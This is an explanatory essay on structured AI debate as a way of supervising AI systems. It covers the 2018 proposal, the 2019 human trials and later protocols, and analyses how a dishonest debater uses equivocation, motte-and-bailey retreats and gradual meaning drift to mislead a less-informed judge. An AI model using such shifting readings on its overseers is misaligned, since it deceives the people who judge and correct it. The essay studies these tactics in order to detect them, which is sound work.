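# Equivocation, Meaning Drift and Commitment Stores in Structured AI Debate

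## How structured AI debate works

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that human supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, each attacks the other's case, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The verdicts serve as the reward in training, so that the systems learn to give answers that withstand attack. Some versions of debate let the two sides write freely, while structured versions make them set out the argument as short claims with marked steps between them, so that a judge can settle the whole dispute by checking one small piece. This requires each claim to mean the same thing wherever the argument uses it, but in early trials human debaters found ways to change what a claim meant from one use to the next.

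### The 2018 proposal

Three researchers at the AI company OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They described a game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The full exchange is needed only during training, and afterwards a user can take a system's opening answer and skip the rest.

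The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The proposal treats this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

The running example is a choice of holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters don't discuss the beaches, the February weather or the case for Hawaii. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong and want to win, they will steer towards the weakest point they can find, so the outcome is evidence about the whole tree. A debater therefore needs to refute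 only one step of the opposing argument.

A counting problem shows the mechanism more exactly. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and suppose Alice states π(x) and π(x/2), which together give a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. About ten steps reduce a range of a thousand numbers to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

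Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one debater offers evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). With polynomially many turns, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered this as an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a statement.

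The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures instead of language. Two game-playing programs, one honest and one dishonest, saw a handwritten digit and revealed its pixels one at a time to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two players chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, under a rule that made the dishonest player name a false digit before play began. Without that rule, the dishonest player could change its false answer during the game and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, and the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%. The result applies only loosely to language, because a pixel cannot be vague in the way a sentence can, but it is an early sign that holding a debater to a fixed claim matters a good deal.

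### Nodes, links and readings

An argument graph represents a debate as short claims, called nodes, with links showing which claims support or attack which others. The root claim answers the original question, and every other node bears on it directly or through other nodes. When Bob argues for Bali, "You should go to Bali" is the root claim and "Your passport will not arrive in time" is a node that attacks it.

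A link is the stated step from one or more nodes to the claim they support or attack. Debaters can challenge links as well as nodes. For example, Bob could grant that the passport will be late but deny that this rules out Bali, perhaps because the traveller can postpone the trip. Some links start from several nodes together. The late passport counts against Bali only when combined with the claim that Bali requires a passport.

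One node can also bear on several claims. The late passport counts against Japan and Peru as much as against Bali, and it supports the broader claim that the traveller should stay in the country. A tree allows each node only one claim above it, so the debaters would have to repeat the passport node under each claim. In a graph, they can write it once and link it to each claim, and a successful attack on it weakens everything that depends on it.

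A reading is one definite proposition that a reasonable person could take a node's wording to state. "Your passport will not arrive in time" has at least two readings. It may mean that the passport will be late if the traveller uses the ordinary service, or that it will be late with any service. Bob's remark about the expedited service refutes only the broader reading, which is also the one that would rule Bali out. When several links leave one node, the graph does not guarantee that they all rely on the same reading.

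### From prose to rounds

In 2018 no dialogue system could have held such a debate in ordinary language, so the first serious trials used people instead of machines. An OpenAI team of Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran them in the second half of 2019. Their *Writeup* describes the design, in which two people who understood the subject debated in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

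The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with one clearly correct answer but no single decisive argument for it. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why.

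At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team showed the transcripts to workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. But the debates remained unreliable even with very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on the task. Barnes and her colleagues then set a stricter target, that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have a plain and systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge over a baseline. They did not claim to have reached the target.

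The main problem in free-text debates was evasion. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or complain that it was too poorly specified to answer. In one debate about ice, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked a new question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, each side ended up repeating its most persuasive passage in slightly different words. A dishonest debater could also do well by breaking the problem up in a misleading way early on, then making individually true claims within that framework.

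Closer reading would not necessarily have helped. Barnes later pointed out on the podcast AXRP that someone listening to two physicists, each insisting that the other has made a mistake, cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters know where the flaw lies, so a debate format has to make use of their knowledge. In free text, the honest debater had no way to force attention onto the flaw.

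The team's answer was recursion, in which each round of the debate takes up one disputed piece of the round before. Barnes and colleagues gave these rules:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write at the same time, and each offers two to four supporting claims. The claim or objection and its support may together take up no more than 250 characters.
2. Each debater then objects to the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total. An objection can target a single supporting claim or the structure of the argument (in graph terms, a node or a link).
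3. The debater under attack concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. Challenging one means staking the debate on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the number of rounds left falls by one. The team had not settled who should choose it, and to be cautious let the dishonest debater do so.
5. When no rounds are left, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides whether the claim in the last round is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

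The two debaters write at the same time so that neither can set the framework first. The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Therefore, if one debater catches the other in a lie, the liar should lose, and the judge can take as true anything that both accept.

A small example in the write-up returns to counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says there are eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and in the last, whether there are two primes "between 5 and 10" or one. The judge can then decide by checking a handful of numbers, provided it is clear whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

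### Debate protocols since 2019

These were early trials with human debaters, and some later work has dropped their structure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) returned to free text, with quoted evidence and a judge who could take part. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained language models with a language-model judge that read the full transcript.

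Protocols with mathematical guarantees still depend on small claims. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one system splits a problem into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end trial of this scheme with language-model agents. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), one debater divides a claim, and the other either picks a part to pursue or shows that the division is too sensitive to small errors. A human judges only the last subclaim.

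The mathematical model represents human judgement as a function that returns 0 or 1 for each question. This simplification is reasonable for proving theorems, but it gives a string of words the same verdict wherever it occurs in the argument. The model therefore cannot represent a claim as true on one reading and false on another.

### Ambiguity in small pieces

Recursion held the dishonest debater to a particular claim but did not fix what the claim meant. Barnes and colleagues reported that ambiguity became a problem "particularly once recursion was introduced", because a dishonest debater could say it had meant whatever suited the part of the argument being challenged. Their remedy, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate.

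They gave two reasons why small claims are so exposed to equivocation. A limit of 250 characters leaves little room to identify a concept precisely, especially one that is new to the judge. Taking a claim out of an argument also removes the context that would have shown how to read it. In the physics debates, phrases that looked straightforward turned out to have several reasonable readings, and the result depended on which one was used. On AXRP, Barnes described the judge as looking through a small window, where each use of a phrase seems natural by itself and only someone who compares the two uses can see the conflict.

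The judge could see the earlier rounds and consult them for context, but had neither the time nor a reason to do so, since the instructions were to concentrate mostly on the last round and the whole task was supposed to take ten minutes. Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018 about a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a hundred-statement debate. In theory such a judge loses no power, but they suspected that a human judge would make more mistakes under this limit.

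The 2019 finding is a judgement from practice. The team had by then stopped making statistical comparisons and was instead running debates internally and fixing whatever failed, so there is no measured rate of ambiguity under recursion to compare with a rate for free text. The mechanism is still plausible. A judge cannot solve the problem by ruling against any debater who says something ambiguous, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will say ambiguous things too.

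## Equivocation and the motte-and-bailey pattern in an argument graph

Because honest debaters also write ambiguous claims, a judge needs to tell a harmless ambiguity from one that a bad argument depends on. Barnes and colleagues described the harmful case with a schema in which a debater tries to establish a claim Y by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y. In an argument graph, X is a node and "X implies Y" is the link from it to Y. The wording of X has at least two reasonable readings. One, X1, is true but does not imply Y, and another, X2, would imply Y but is false.

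If the opponent attacks the node X, the debater says that X meant X1, which is true. If the opponent attacks the link from X to Y, the debater says that X meant X2, from which Y follows. Each defence is good by itself, but no single reading of X is both true and sufficient for Y.

Alice's objection to Bali can work this way. She can defend the node "Your passport will not arrive in time" by reading it as a claim about ordinary service, which is true, and defend the link by reading the node as a claim about any service, which would rule Bali out but is false.

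### An exact definition

An argument equivocates when it seems to work only because an expression has one reading in one place and another elsewhere. More precisely, for each node or link p that depends on the expression, let D(p) be the set of readings on which a debater can defend p. The argument equivocates if every D(p) contains at least one reading but no reading belongs to all of them. In the schema, D(node) contains only X1 and D(link) contains only X2.

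The definition needs both halves. If some D(p) is empty, that part is bad on every reading, and the opponent can attack it without discussing what the words mean. If some reading belongs to every D(p), the argument works on that reading, however many others the words allow.

The Groningen philosopher van Laar, in *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective*, gives a similar definition in terms of what an opponent would accept. He calls the premises of an argument its reasons, and the step from them to the conclusion its warrant, which corresponds to a link. A proponent equivocates when three conditions hold:

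1. The opponent can distinguish several readings of the argument.
2. On at least one reading the opponent accepts all the reasons, and on at least one other reading the opponent accepts the warrant.
3. Whichever reading the proponent chooses, the argument fails, because the opponent ends up rejecting either the warrant or one of the reasons.

Van Laar borrows the terms "bite" and "bearing" from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. An argument has bite when it starts from reasons the opponent accepts, and bearing when those reasons lead to the conclusion. A good argument needs both on the same reading, but an equivocal argument has only one or the other on each reading.

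Van Laar's main example comes from a Dutch criminal case. A man called W.B., who had lost his licence and had been drinking, wanted to move his car somewhere safer. He walked beside it, pushing it towards a parking lot with the motor running, and the police arrested him. Van Laar imagines W.B.'s lawyer arguing that his client did not drive a car, and that a court can convict him only if he did. If "drive" has its strict sense, the judge agrees that W.B. did not drive, but denies that the law requires driving in that sense. If it has the statute's wider sense, the judge agrees about what the law requires but says that W.B. did drive.

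The lawyer may be equivocating by accident. Van Laar thinks people often do, because they misjudge how a listener will understand a word or which steps the listener will accept. An equivocal argument is therefore weak evidence that a debater is dishonest, but it can mislead a judge just as badly when the equivocation is accidental.

His definition assumes an opponent who can be persuaded, but an opponent in a zero-sum debate gains by rejecting everything. For AI debate, the definition needs to use the judge's acceptance instead, once both sides have had a chance to explain the readings.

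### The primes example in full

The debate about counting primes shows the definition at work on numbers small enough to check by hand. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the debater supports the root claim with two nodes and a link:

- **Node A:** There are 3 primes between 0 and 5.
- **Node B:** There are 2 primes between 5 and 10.
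- **Link:** The two intervals do not overlap, so adding the counts gives the number of primes up to 10.

Everything depends on whether "between" includes the numbers at the ends.

| Reading of "between" | Node A | Node B | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends included | Holds (2, 3, 5) | Holds (5, 7) | Fails: the sum counts 5 twice |
| Lower end excluded | Holds (2, 3, 5) | Fails (only 7) | Holds |
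| Both ends excluded | Fails (only 2, 3) | Fails (only 7) | Fails: no overlap, but the sum leaves out 5 |
| Upper end excluded | Fails (only 2, 3) | Holds (5, 7) | Holds |

The last reading is less common in ordinary speech, but programmers often count this way. It leaves out 10, which makes no difference because 10 is not prime. When both ends are excluded, the intervals don't overlap, so half of the link is true. However, the step to a total for all the numbers up to 10 still fails.

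Each part holds on two of the four readings, but no reading makes all three hold. If the opponent attacks node A, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent attacks node B, the debater lists 5 and 7. If the opponent attacks the link, the debater says the second interval begins just after the first ends. The debater has then used 5 in both nodes but denied, in defending the link, that the intervals share it.

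No reading of "between" makes both nodes and the link hold, because the root claim would then be true, and it is false. The same reasoning applies whenever the root claim is false and the links guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion. It does not protect against equivocation when the root claim is true, since a debater can equivocate while arguing for a correct answer.

The table also shows that checking two parts at a time is not enough. Nodes A and B both hold if "between" includes both ends. Node A and the link both hold if "between" excludes the lower end, and node B and the link both hold if it excludes the upper end. A judge could compare every pair of parts, find a shared reading each time, and miss the fault. To find it, the judge has to fix one meaning of "between" and apply it to the whole argument.

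### Why judging each part separately goes wrong

A judge who assigns probabilities can make the same mistake. In an invented example using the same schema, the judge gives X1 and "X2 implies Y" a 95% probability each, but gives X2 and "X1 implies Y" only 10% each. If we assume for simplicity that the node and the link are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities.

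If the judge looks at the node and the link separately, and charitably gives each its best reading, the argument seems strong:

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

If the judge keeps to X1 throughout, the node is likely but the link is not. If the judge keeps to X2, the link is likely but the node is not. The result is the same in both cases:

0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

Charitable reading, though normally a virtue, makes this bad argument look nearly ten times better than it is. A judge who knows about the ambiguity can still overrate the argument. Suppose the judge considers both readings equally likely and averages over them for each part. The node and the link each get (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525, which gives about 0.28 for the argument, still almost three times too high. The judge should instead evaluate the whole argument on each reading and then average the results, which gives 0.095 again.

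Recursive debate makes the problem worse, because the judge rules only on the last small claim and doesn't multiply any probabilities. With these numbers, a debater who can choose the reading after seeing the attack has a 95% chance of surviving it, whether the opponent attacked the node or the link. A judge can safely settle a large argument by checking one piece only if the debater can't change what the other pieces mean.

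Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a term with two readings need not be a serious problem, because the honest debater can ask which one the other side meant. It becomes serious when the judge cannot read enough text to settle the meaning of the term along with every other concept in the debate. At least two readings then remain after every clarification, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them. The honest debater can try to explain that the reading used to defend one part of the argument would ruin another, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably even in a dispute about whether "the iceberg" included the air trapped inside it.

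### One node under several claims

When one node supports several claims, each link may depend on a different reading of it. "Your passport will not arrive in time" might support two pieces of advice, "You should pay for the expedited service" and "You should not go to Bali". The first makes sense only if the passport would be late with the ordinary service but on time with the expedited one. The second makes sense only if it would be late even with the expedited service, in which case paying for that service would be a waste of money.

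The number of ways to mix readings grows quickly as a node gains readings or links. If a node has two readings and three outgoing links, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a reading to its own defence and to each link, and only two of them keep the same reading throughout. A recursive debate is likely to examine only one of the three links.

Sharing a node also lets one successful defence support every claim above it. If Alice had to repeat the passport claim under each piece of advice, Bob could attack each copy in its own context. In a graph she defends it once, perhaps on the ordinary-service reading. This saves the judge time if the node has a fixed meaning, but if the meaning shifts between uses, one lenient judgement affects every claim that depends on the node.

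Splitting the node is better than deleting it, since one of the two pieces of advice is sound. The two new nodes are "Your passport will be late with the ordinary service" and "Your passport will be late with any service", and each link is attached to the version it depends on. Bob can then refute the any-service node, which removes the case against Bali but keeps the advice to pay for faster service.

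In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) described the same kind of reuse across a literature. An author gives a familiar word a second meaning, readers come to accept the double use, and other authors build on it. Shackel called such a word an equivocal fulcrum and wrote that one "is good for a million fallacious equivocations".

### The motte-and-bailey pattern

The same paper introduced the motte-and-bailey doctrine, named after a type of medieval castle. The owners lived in the bailey, a pleasant area of land behind a ditch, and withdrew to the motte, a mound with a dark stone tower, when attackers pressed them hard. They came back out once the attackers gave up. In Shackel's comparison, the bailey is a set of claims that people want to hold but cannot easily defend, and the motte is a set of dull claims that they can defend. "Systematic vacillation" between the two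 reveals such a doctrine.

Shackel called the simplest case a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous statement with one reading that is trivially true and another that is exciting but false, so that the false reading seems credible because of the true one. He mainly criticized postmodernist writers such as Michel Foucault, who defined "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substituted that definition for the word throughout a passage about truth and power, an apparently radical claim about truth became an ordinary remark about institutions. In another passage, he numbered fourteen places where the notion of truth appears and judged that eight needed Foucault's definition, three needed the ordinary meaning, and three could take either.

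This is one critic's interpretation of an opponent, in an openly mocking paper, and Shackel admits he has no room to defend his larger diagnosis of postmodernism in detail. But his method of labelling each occurrence of a term with the reading it needs does not depend on that diagnosis, and would work equally well on the nodes and links of a debate.

Shackel later objected, on the blog Practical Ethics, to the now common descriptions of the motte-and-bailey as a fallacy or a kind of strategic equivocation. The doctrine is not a fallacy, because a fallacy is an invalid argument and the doctrine is a body of propositions. A retreat from the bailey to the motte also need not give one word two meanings, because the two positions may be worded quite differently. The doctrine does create opportunities for bad arguments, the crudest of which has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey".

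*All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, a Slate Star Codex blog post that helped to popularise the motte-and-bailey idea, gives an example that shows how the pattern differs from equivocation. Sellers of a quack remedy claim that it cures cancer. When someone produces evidence that it does not, they reply that patients need hope and that even a placebo can comfort them. Once the critic leaves, they go back to promising a cure. "It cures cancer" and "it comforts patients" are plainly different claims, and no word has changed its meaning.

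The motte-and-bailey pattern is hardest to see in an argument graph when it works through equivocation. If the quack writes "The remedy comforts patients" as a node, it can support "The remedy cures cancer" only through a link. The link makes the step from motte to bailey explicit, and anyone who reads it can see that it is bad. If the node instead reads "The remedy helps people with cancer", it covers both positions. The quack can defend it by pointing to comfort and use it to argue for a cure, and nothing in the graph looks out of place.

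Shackel also discusses doctrines where some supporters assert the bailey while others defend the motte. He thinks it is unfair to accuse any one supporter of a fallacy, although critics can still fault the doctrine. This complication mostly disappears in a two-sided debate, where each debater answers for everything on their side of the graph.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, clarification and retreat

Some apparent equivocations are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes ambiguity as a word or phrase having more than one meaning. Most words do, and context usually settles which meaning the speaker intends. An ambiguous node causes no problem if everything that depends on it works under the same reading.

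Ambiguity is easier to exploit when a word's meanings are closely related. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) explains why examples built on unrelated meanings, such as the bank of a river and a bank that lends money, rarely fool anyone. The word "obligatory" is more likely to mislead. Someone can say that stopping at a red light is obligatory, and so is helping a person in need, without the sentence sounding odd, even though the law requires one and morality the other. Linguists call a word with closely related meanings polysemous. "Obligatory" also has a general meaning, "required by law or morality", that covers both, so a listener can slide from one meaning to the other without noticing. The paper supports this with examples and a linguistic test rather than data on what listeners miss, but it fits the physics debates, where the phrases that caused trouble had closely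 related meanings.

Vagueness is a different fault, in which a word may have only one meaning but no sharp boundary. If Bob says that the expedited service is quick, nobody can say exactly how many days would be too many. This is harmless as long as the boundary stays roughly fixed. It becomes equivocation if Bob counts three weeks as quick when he defends the claim, then uses the claim to conclude that the passport will arrive within a fortnight. Under the definition above, each possible boundary is a separate reading.

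An honest clarification may look like a retreat to the motte, but an honest debater also gives up any link that the clarified claim no longer supports. If Alice says that she meant only the ordinary service, she should reword the node and accept that it no longer rules out Bali. If she keeps the link that rules out Bali, she is using the clarification to cover an equivocation.

She may also admit that she did mean any service, say that she was wrong, and fall back on the weaker claim. This is an open retreat, and it is how people ought to respond to a good objection. It becomes the motte-and-bailey pattern only if she later relies on the abandoned claim again without offering a new defence of it. She can return to it honestly if she has since found better evidence. A judge cannot always distinguish an honest retreat from a tactical one in a single exchange, because both can use the same words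 and differ only in what the debater relies on afterwards. Gradual change in meaning is even harder to classify, since there may be no single point where the debater switched.

### What kind of mistake equivocation is

Textbooks usually list equivocation among the logical fallacies. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, argues that the mistake is epistemological, meaning that it concerns the speaker's reasons for believing the premises. In the argument "bats are mammals, bats have handles, therefore some mammals have handles", the conclusion follows if "bats" means the same thing in both premises. But nobody has good reason to believe both premises, whether "bats" refers to animals or sports equipment.

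An argument does not equivocate merely because one of its premises is false on every reading. If someone argues that bats are mammals, bats swim, and therefore some mammals swim, Stoneham would count the second premise as an ordinary false claim. There is no equivocation, because the speaker does not rely on another sense of a word to support the premise. The definition above also excludes this case, since a debater who cannot defend "Bats swim" on any reading has an empty D(p).

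Serious cases are harder to recognise. Stoneham considers the argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality, and equality between people is impossible given their unavoidable differences. "Equality" might mean the same outcome for everyone or equal treatment. To tell whether the argument equivocates, one has to ask the speaker for their reasons, because the wording alone will not show it, and check whether those reasons support both premises when "equality" has the same meaning in each.

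A program that replaced each claim with a letter would classify "X, and X implies Y, therefore Y" as valid, even if X meant something different in each premise. To find the equivocation, a judge has to check which reading of X the nodes beneath it support and compare that with the reading the link above it needs. If the evidence beneath the passport node consists only of waiting times for the ordinary service, the node cannot support a link that requires a claim about every service.

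Stoneham's account fits the dishonest debater less neatly in one respect. He holds that an equivocator intends a single reading but lacks the reasons to support it, while someone who intends no single reading is arguing invalidly rather than equivocating. The debater whom Barnes and her colleagues describe may not settle on a reading until the attack comes. Stoneham's distinction makes sense for explaining what went wrong in a person's thinking, but a judge cannot see what a debater intended, and the remedy in both cases is to ask for one reading on which the debater can defend every part.

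### When the accusation is the trick

A charge of equivocation is easy to make because almost any short claim has a second reading. A dishonest debater could answer every strong argument by finding that reading and accusing the other side of equivocating. Slate Star Codex describes a similar standoff between people who know about both the motte-and-bailey and its mirror image, the weak man, in which a critic attacks the worst version of a view that anyone holds. They can accuse each other indefinitely, with the defender saying that the critic picked an unfair target and the critic saying that the defender switched to a claim that is easier to defend.

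The post recommends debating specific propositions instead of vague clouds of ideas, and suggests that if it is even slightly hard to tell who is cheating, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. This is sensible advice for arguments about feminism or religion, but it is too optimistic for AI debate, because the physics debaters argued about specific propositions in very few words and ambiguity still decided results.

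Some accusations of equivocation fail because the difference between the two readings does no harm. Suppose Alice proves that the passport will be late with any service, then uses the node only to show that the ordinary service is too slow. Her argument works because the strong reading she defended implies the weaker one she relied on. An accuser has to show that the arguer defended a weaker reading than the one she relied on, not merely that the two readings differ.

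A third reading may also save the argument. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* discusses an argument with two premises, that everything the law prescribes is obligatory and that we should disapprove when someone fails to do what is obligatory. The conclusion is that we should disapprove when someone fails to do what the law prescribes. A critic can object that "obligatory" has a legal sense in the first premise and a moral sense in the second. The speaker can answer that it meant "required by law or morality" in both. That makes the first premise easy to defend and the second much more contentious, but the two sides are now arguing about whether to disapprove of lawbreaking rather than about the meaning of a word. The paper advises critics to check for a reasonable defence like this before accusing anyone of a fallacy.

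For these reasons, van Laar puts the burden of proof on the accuser, and makes it heavier for a charge of equivocation than for a complaint of ambiguity. Someone who complains of ambiguity has to state the different readings, and someone who alleges equivocation also has to claim that they will win whichever reading the other side chooses. In an argument graph, the accuser should be able to name the reading the debater used to defend the node, the link that needs a different reading, and what fails in the argument if either reading is used throughout.

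The accused can answer much more briefly. Stoneham's account implies that a defence should give reasons for each premise on a single reading. An honest debater with a sound argument can do that by rewording the node and leaving its links in place. If Alice has evidence that every passport service is too slow, she can add "with any service" to the node and show the evidence. If she has only the waiting time for the ordinary service, the new wording gives Bob a false claim to attack.

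## How meanings drift along a chain of claims

In meaning drift, a claim changes its meaning gradually, without a clear switch between two readings. Suppose Alice writes that the passport office is running behind. She restates this as "Passports are taking longer than usual", then as "Passports are arriving late", and finally as "Your passport will not arrive in time". Each wording is close to the one before it, but the first describes an office and the last predicts that one traveller will not get a passport in time. Drift is hard to object to because no single step seems responsible for the change.

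### The presumption of constant meaning

People could not hold a discussion if they had to define each word every time they used it. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin held that they rely instead on "a presumption of meaning-constancy in the absence of evidence to the contrary". *The Presumptions of Meaning* (Macagno, 2011) builds on this idea. Hamblin compared the presumption to a court's presumption that the accused is innocent. People use it to proceed when they have no evidence, but it is not itself a reason to think that the meaning stayed the same. Anyone who claims that a word has changed its meaning has to support the claim.

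This burden is easier to meet for a single switch in meaning than for drift. The accuser can show a single switch by quoting the two uses and saying what the term means in each. When the meaning drifts, the debater can answer at every step that nothing important changed, and will be nearly right each time. The accuser then does better to show that the first and last uses differ, without trying to find the step responsible.

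Macagno adds a presumption of ordinary meaning. Speakers assume listeners know a word's ordinary meaning, and listeners assume speakers are using the word that way. A listener can rebut the presumption by showing that the word is a technical or legal term, that its ordinary meaning is not what the speaker supposes, or that it has more than one meaning in the context. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), for example, a drug trafficker with a gun in his car argued that to "carry" a firearm means to have it on one's person. Dictionaries supported both senses, so the Supreme Court looked at how newspapers used the word and ruled against him.

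### Silent redefinition

Macagno mainly discusses speakers who redefine a word without telling anyone. The speaker uses the new meaning to classify something, and listeners draw conclusions from the old one. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that US military operations in Libya did not need congressional authorisation because they were not "hostilities". According to Macagno, the administration relied on an unstated definition that covered only ground troops, sustained fighting and exchanges of fire. Congress would ordinarily take the word to cover any act of warfare, including bombing, and it did not accept the argument.

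Macagno judges the administration by the ordinary meaning of the word. But the dispute was about what the law required, and on his own account a legal definition can override ordinary usage. Even if the administration had a legal case, the example still shows how a silent redefinition works.

Redefinitions can also build on one another. Macagno describes how promoters of Nazi racial policy introduced the term "negative eugenics" for a programme they never publicly defined. It included sterilisation and sometimes "euthanasia", a word they had also silently widened. The public understood euthanasia as relieving the incurably ill of unbearable suffering, while the promoters used the word for killing sick people, Jewish children and others they considered racially inferior. Someone who asked what "negative eugenics" covered would have heard the familiar word "euthanasia" and might not have asked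 what that meant.

### Standards that move with the conversation

A word's meaning can also shift because people apply it more or less strictly as they talk. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, David Lewis (1979) argued that the standard of precision can adjust to fit what people say, a process he called accommodation. If someone says "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, the standard drops enough to make the remark acceptable, and "France is hexagonal" becomes acceptable too. If someone denies that Italy is boot-shaped and points out the differences, the standard rises and France no longer counts as hexagonal.

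Lewis noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall, because extra strictness seems commendable even when it hinders the conversation. The philosopher Peter Unger had argued that hardly anything is flat, since one can always find something flatter than a given pavement or desk. Lewis replied that Unger was raising the standard, and that people had been right to call the pavement flat under the old one. A debater could use Unger's method against almost any claim, so a judge should ask which standard applied when the other side made the claim.

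Loose standards can cause trouble even when they don't move. Lewis pointed out that people accept a vague sentence as "true enough" if it is true on most reasonable ways of drawing the boundary, but that valid reasoning does not always preserve this property. An invented example shows how badly it can fail. Suppose there are ten equally reasonable views about the longest delivery time that counts as quick: 10 days, 11 days, and so on up to 19. On every view, a 10-day service is quick. Now add ten premises:

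- If a 10-day service is quick, so is an 11-day service.
- If an 11-day service is quick, so is a 12-day service.
- The same for each further day, ending with: if a 19-day service is quick, so is a 20-day service.

Each premise is true on nine of the ten reasonable views and false on the other. A judge who accepts every premise because nine views support it will end up accepting that a 20-day service is quick, which the premises together imply but which is false on all ten views.

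### Drift without deceit

Meanings shift in ordinary argument even when nobody is trying to mislead. In *Semantic Shifts In Argumentative Processes* (1998), Deppermann followed the word "freedom" through a recorded public debate about environmental policy. Meyer, who represented a packaging producer, used it to mean deciding without interference what to buy and where to travel. An audience member replied that one person's freedom stops where another's begins. Weiss, a theologian, said that shoppers had no freedom, since they could only buy goods in throwaway packaging, and then asked how much freedom consumption took away from them. Later she called for limits on the consumer freedom she had said did not exist.

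Deppermann explains this by what he calls local semantic elaboration, in which speakers fill in a vague shared meaning to suit their point. "Being allowed to do whatever one wants" would fit most of the uses of "freedom", but it leaves out much of what each speaker relied on. The question under discussion often changed along with the word's meaning. Meyer was asking who should define a good life, while his critic in the audience was asking how far freedom should reach.

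He found an equivocation. Meyer had said that consumers should be free to choose the products they prefer, and Weiss claimed to refute him by saying that they could not choose environmentally friendly ones. But he thinks most of the shifts were not fallacies, and that some helped the speakers develop their positions. *Argumentation Keywords and Worldviews* (2006) goes further, arguing that argumentation, unlike formal demonstration, depends on keywords whose meanings vary to persuade anyone.

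The speakers often dismissed each other's points as irrelevant, but Deppermann never found them complaining of equivocation. They treated each use of "freedom" as an expression of the other side's general outlook. This finding comes from a close reading of one debate, and AI debaters would have a stronger reason to complain because exposing a shift in meaning could win them the round. Even so, a judge should not take an opponent's silence as evidence that a meaning has stayed the same.

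### Paraphrase and compression

Debaters in an argument graph often have to restate claims to fit a character limit or carry a point into a new round, and their opponents restate them too. Van Laar (2007), in *I Suppose You Meant to Say*, classifies the ways a critic might restate a claim. The critic might restate "Bob is Ann's brother" as "Ann is Bob's sister", which keeps the meaning, or as "Bob has some family", which follows from the original but is less informative. Restating "Bob and Ann are related" as "Bob and Ann are brother and sister" adds information.

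A claim can drift almost anywhere if one step drops information and the next adds some. "Bob is Ann's brother" might become "Bob has some family" and then "Bob has a wife". Each claim is clearly related to the one before it, but the last has nothing to do with Ann.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss in language models. In their main experiments, they had models translate short book summaries, film scripts and news articles from English into another language and back, up to 100 times, and compared each new English version with the original. In one news item, translated through Thai, a lorry driver was originally fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. The story was still nearly right after two rounds. By the tenth, a bus had received the fine, and by the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation because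 a rock had hit it. After 100 rounds, the compensation went to a small car.

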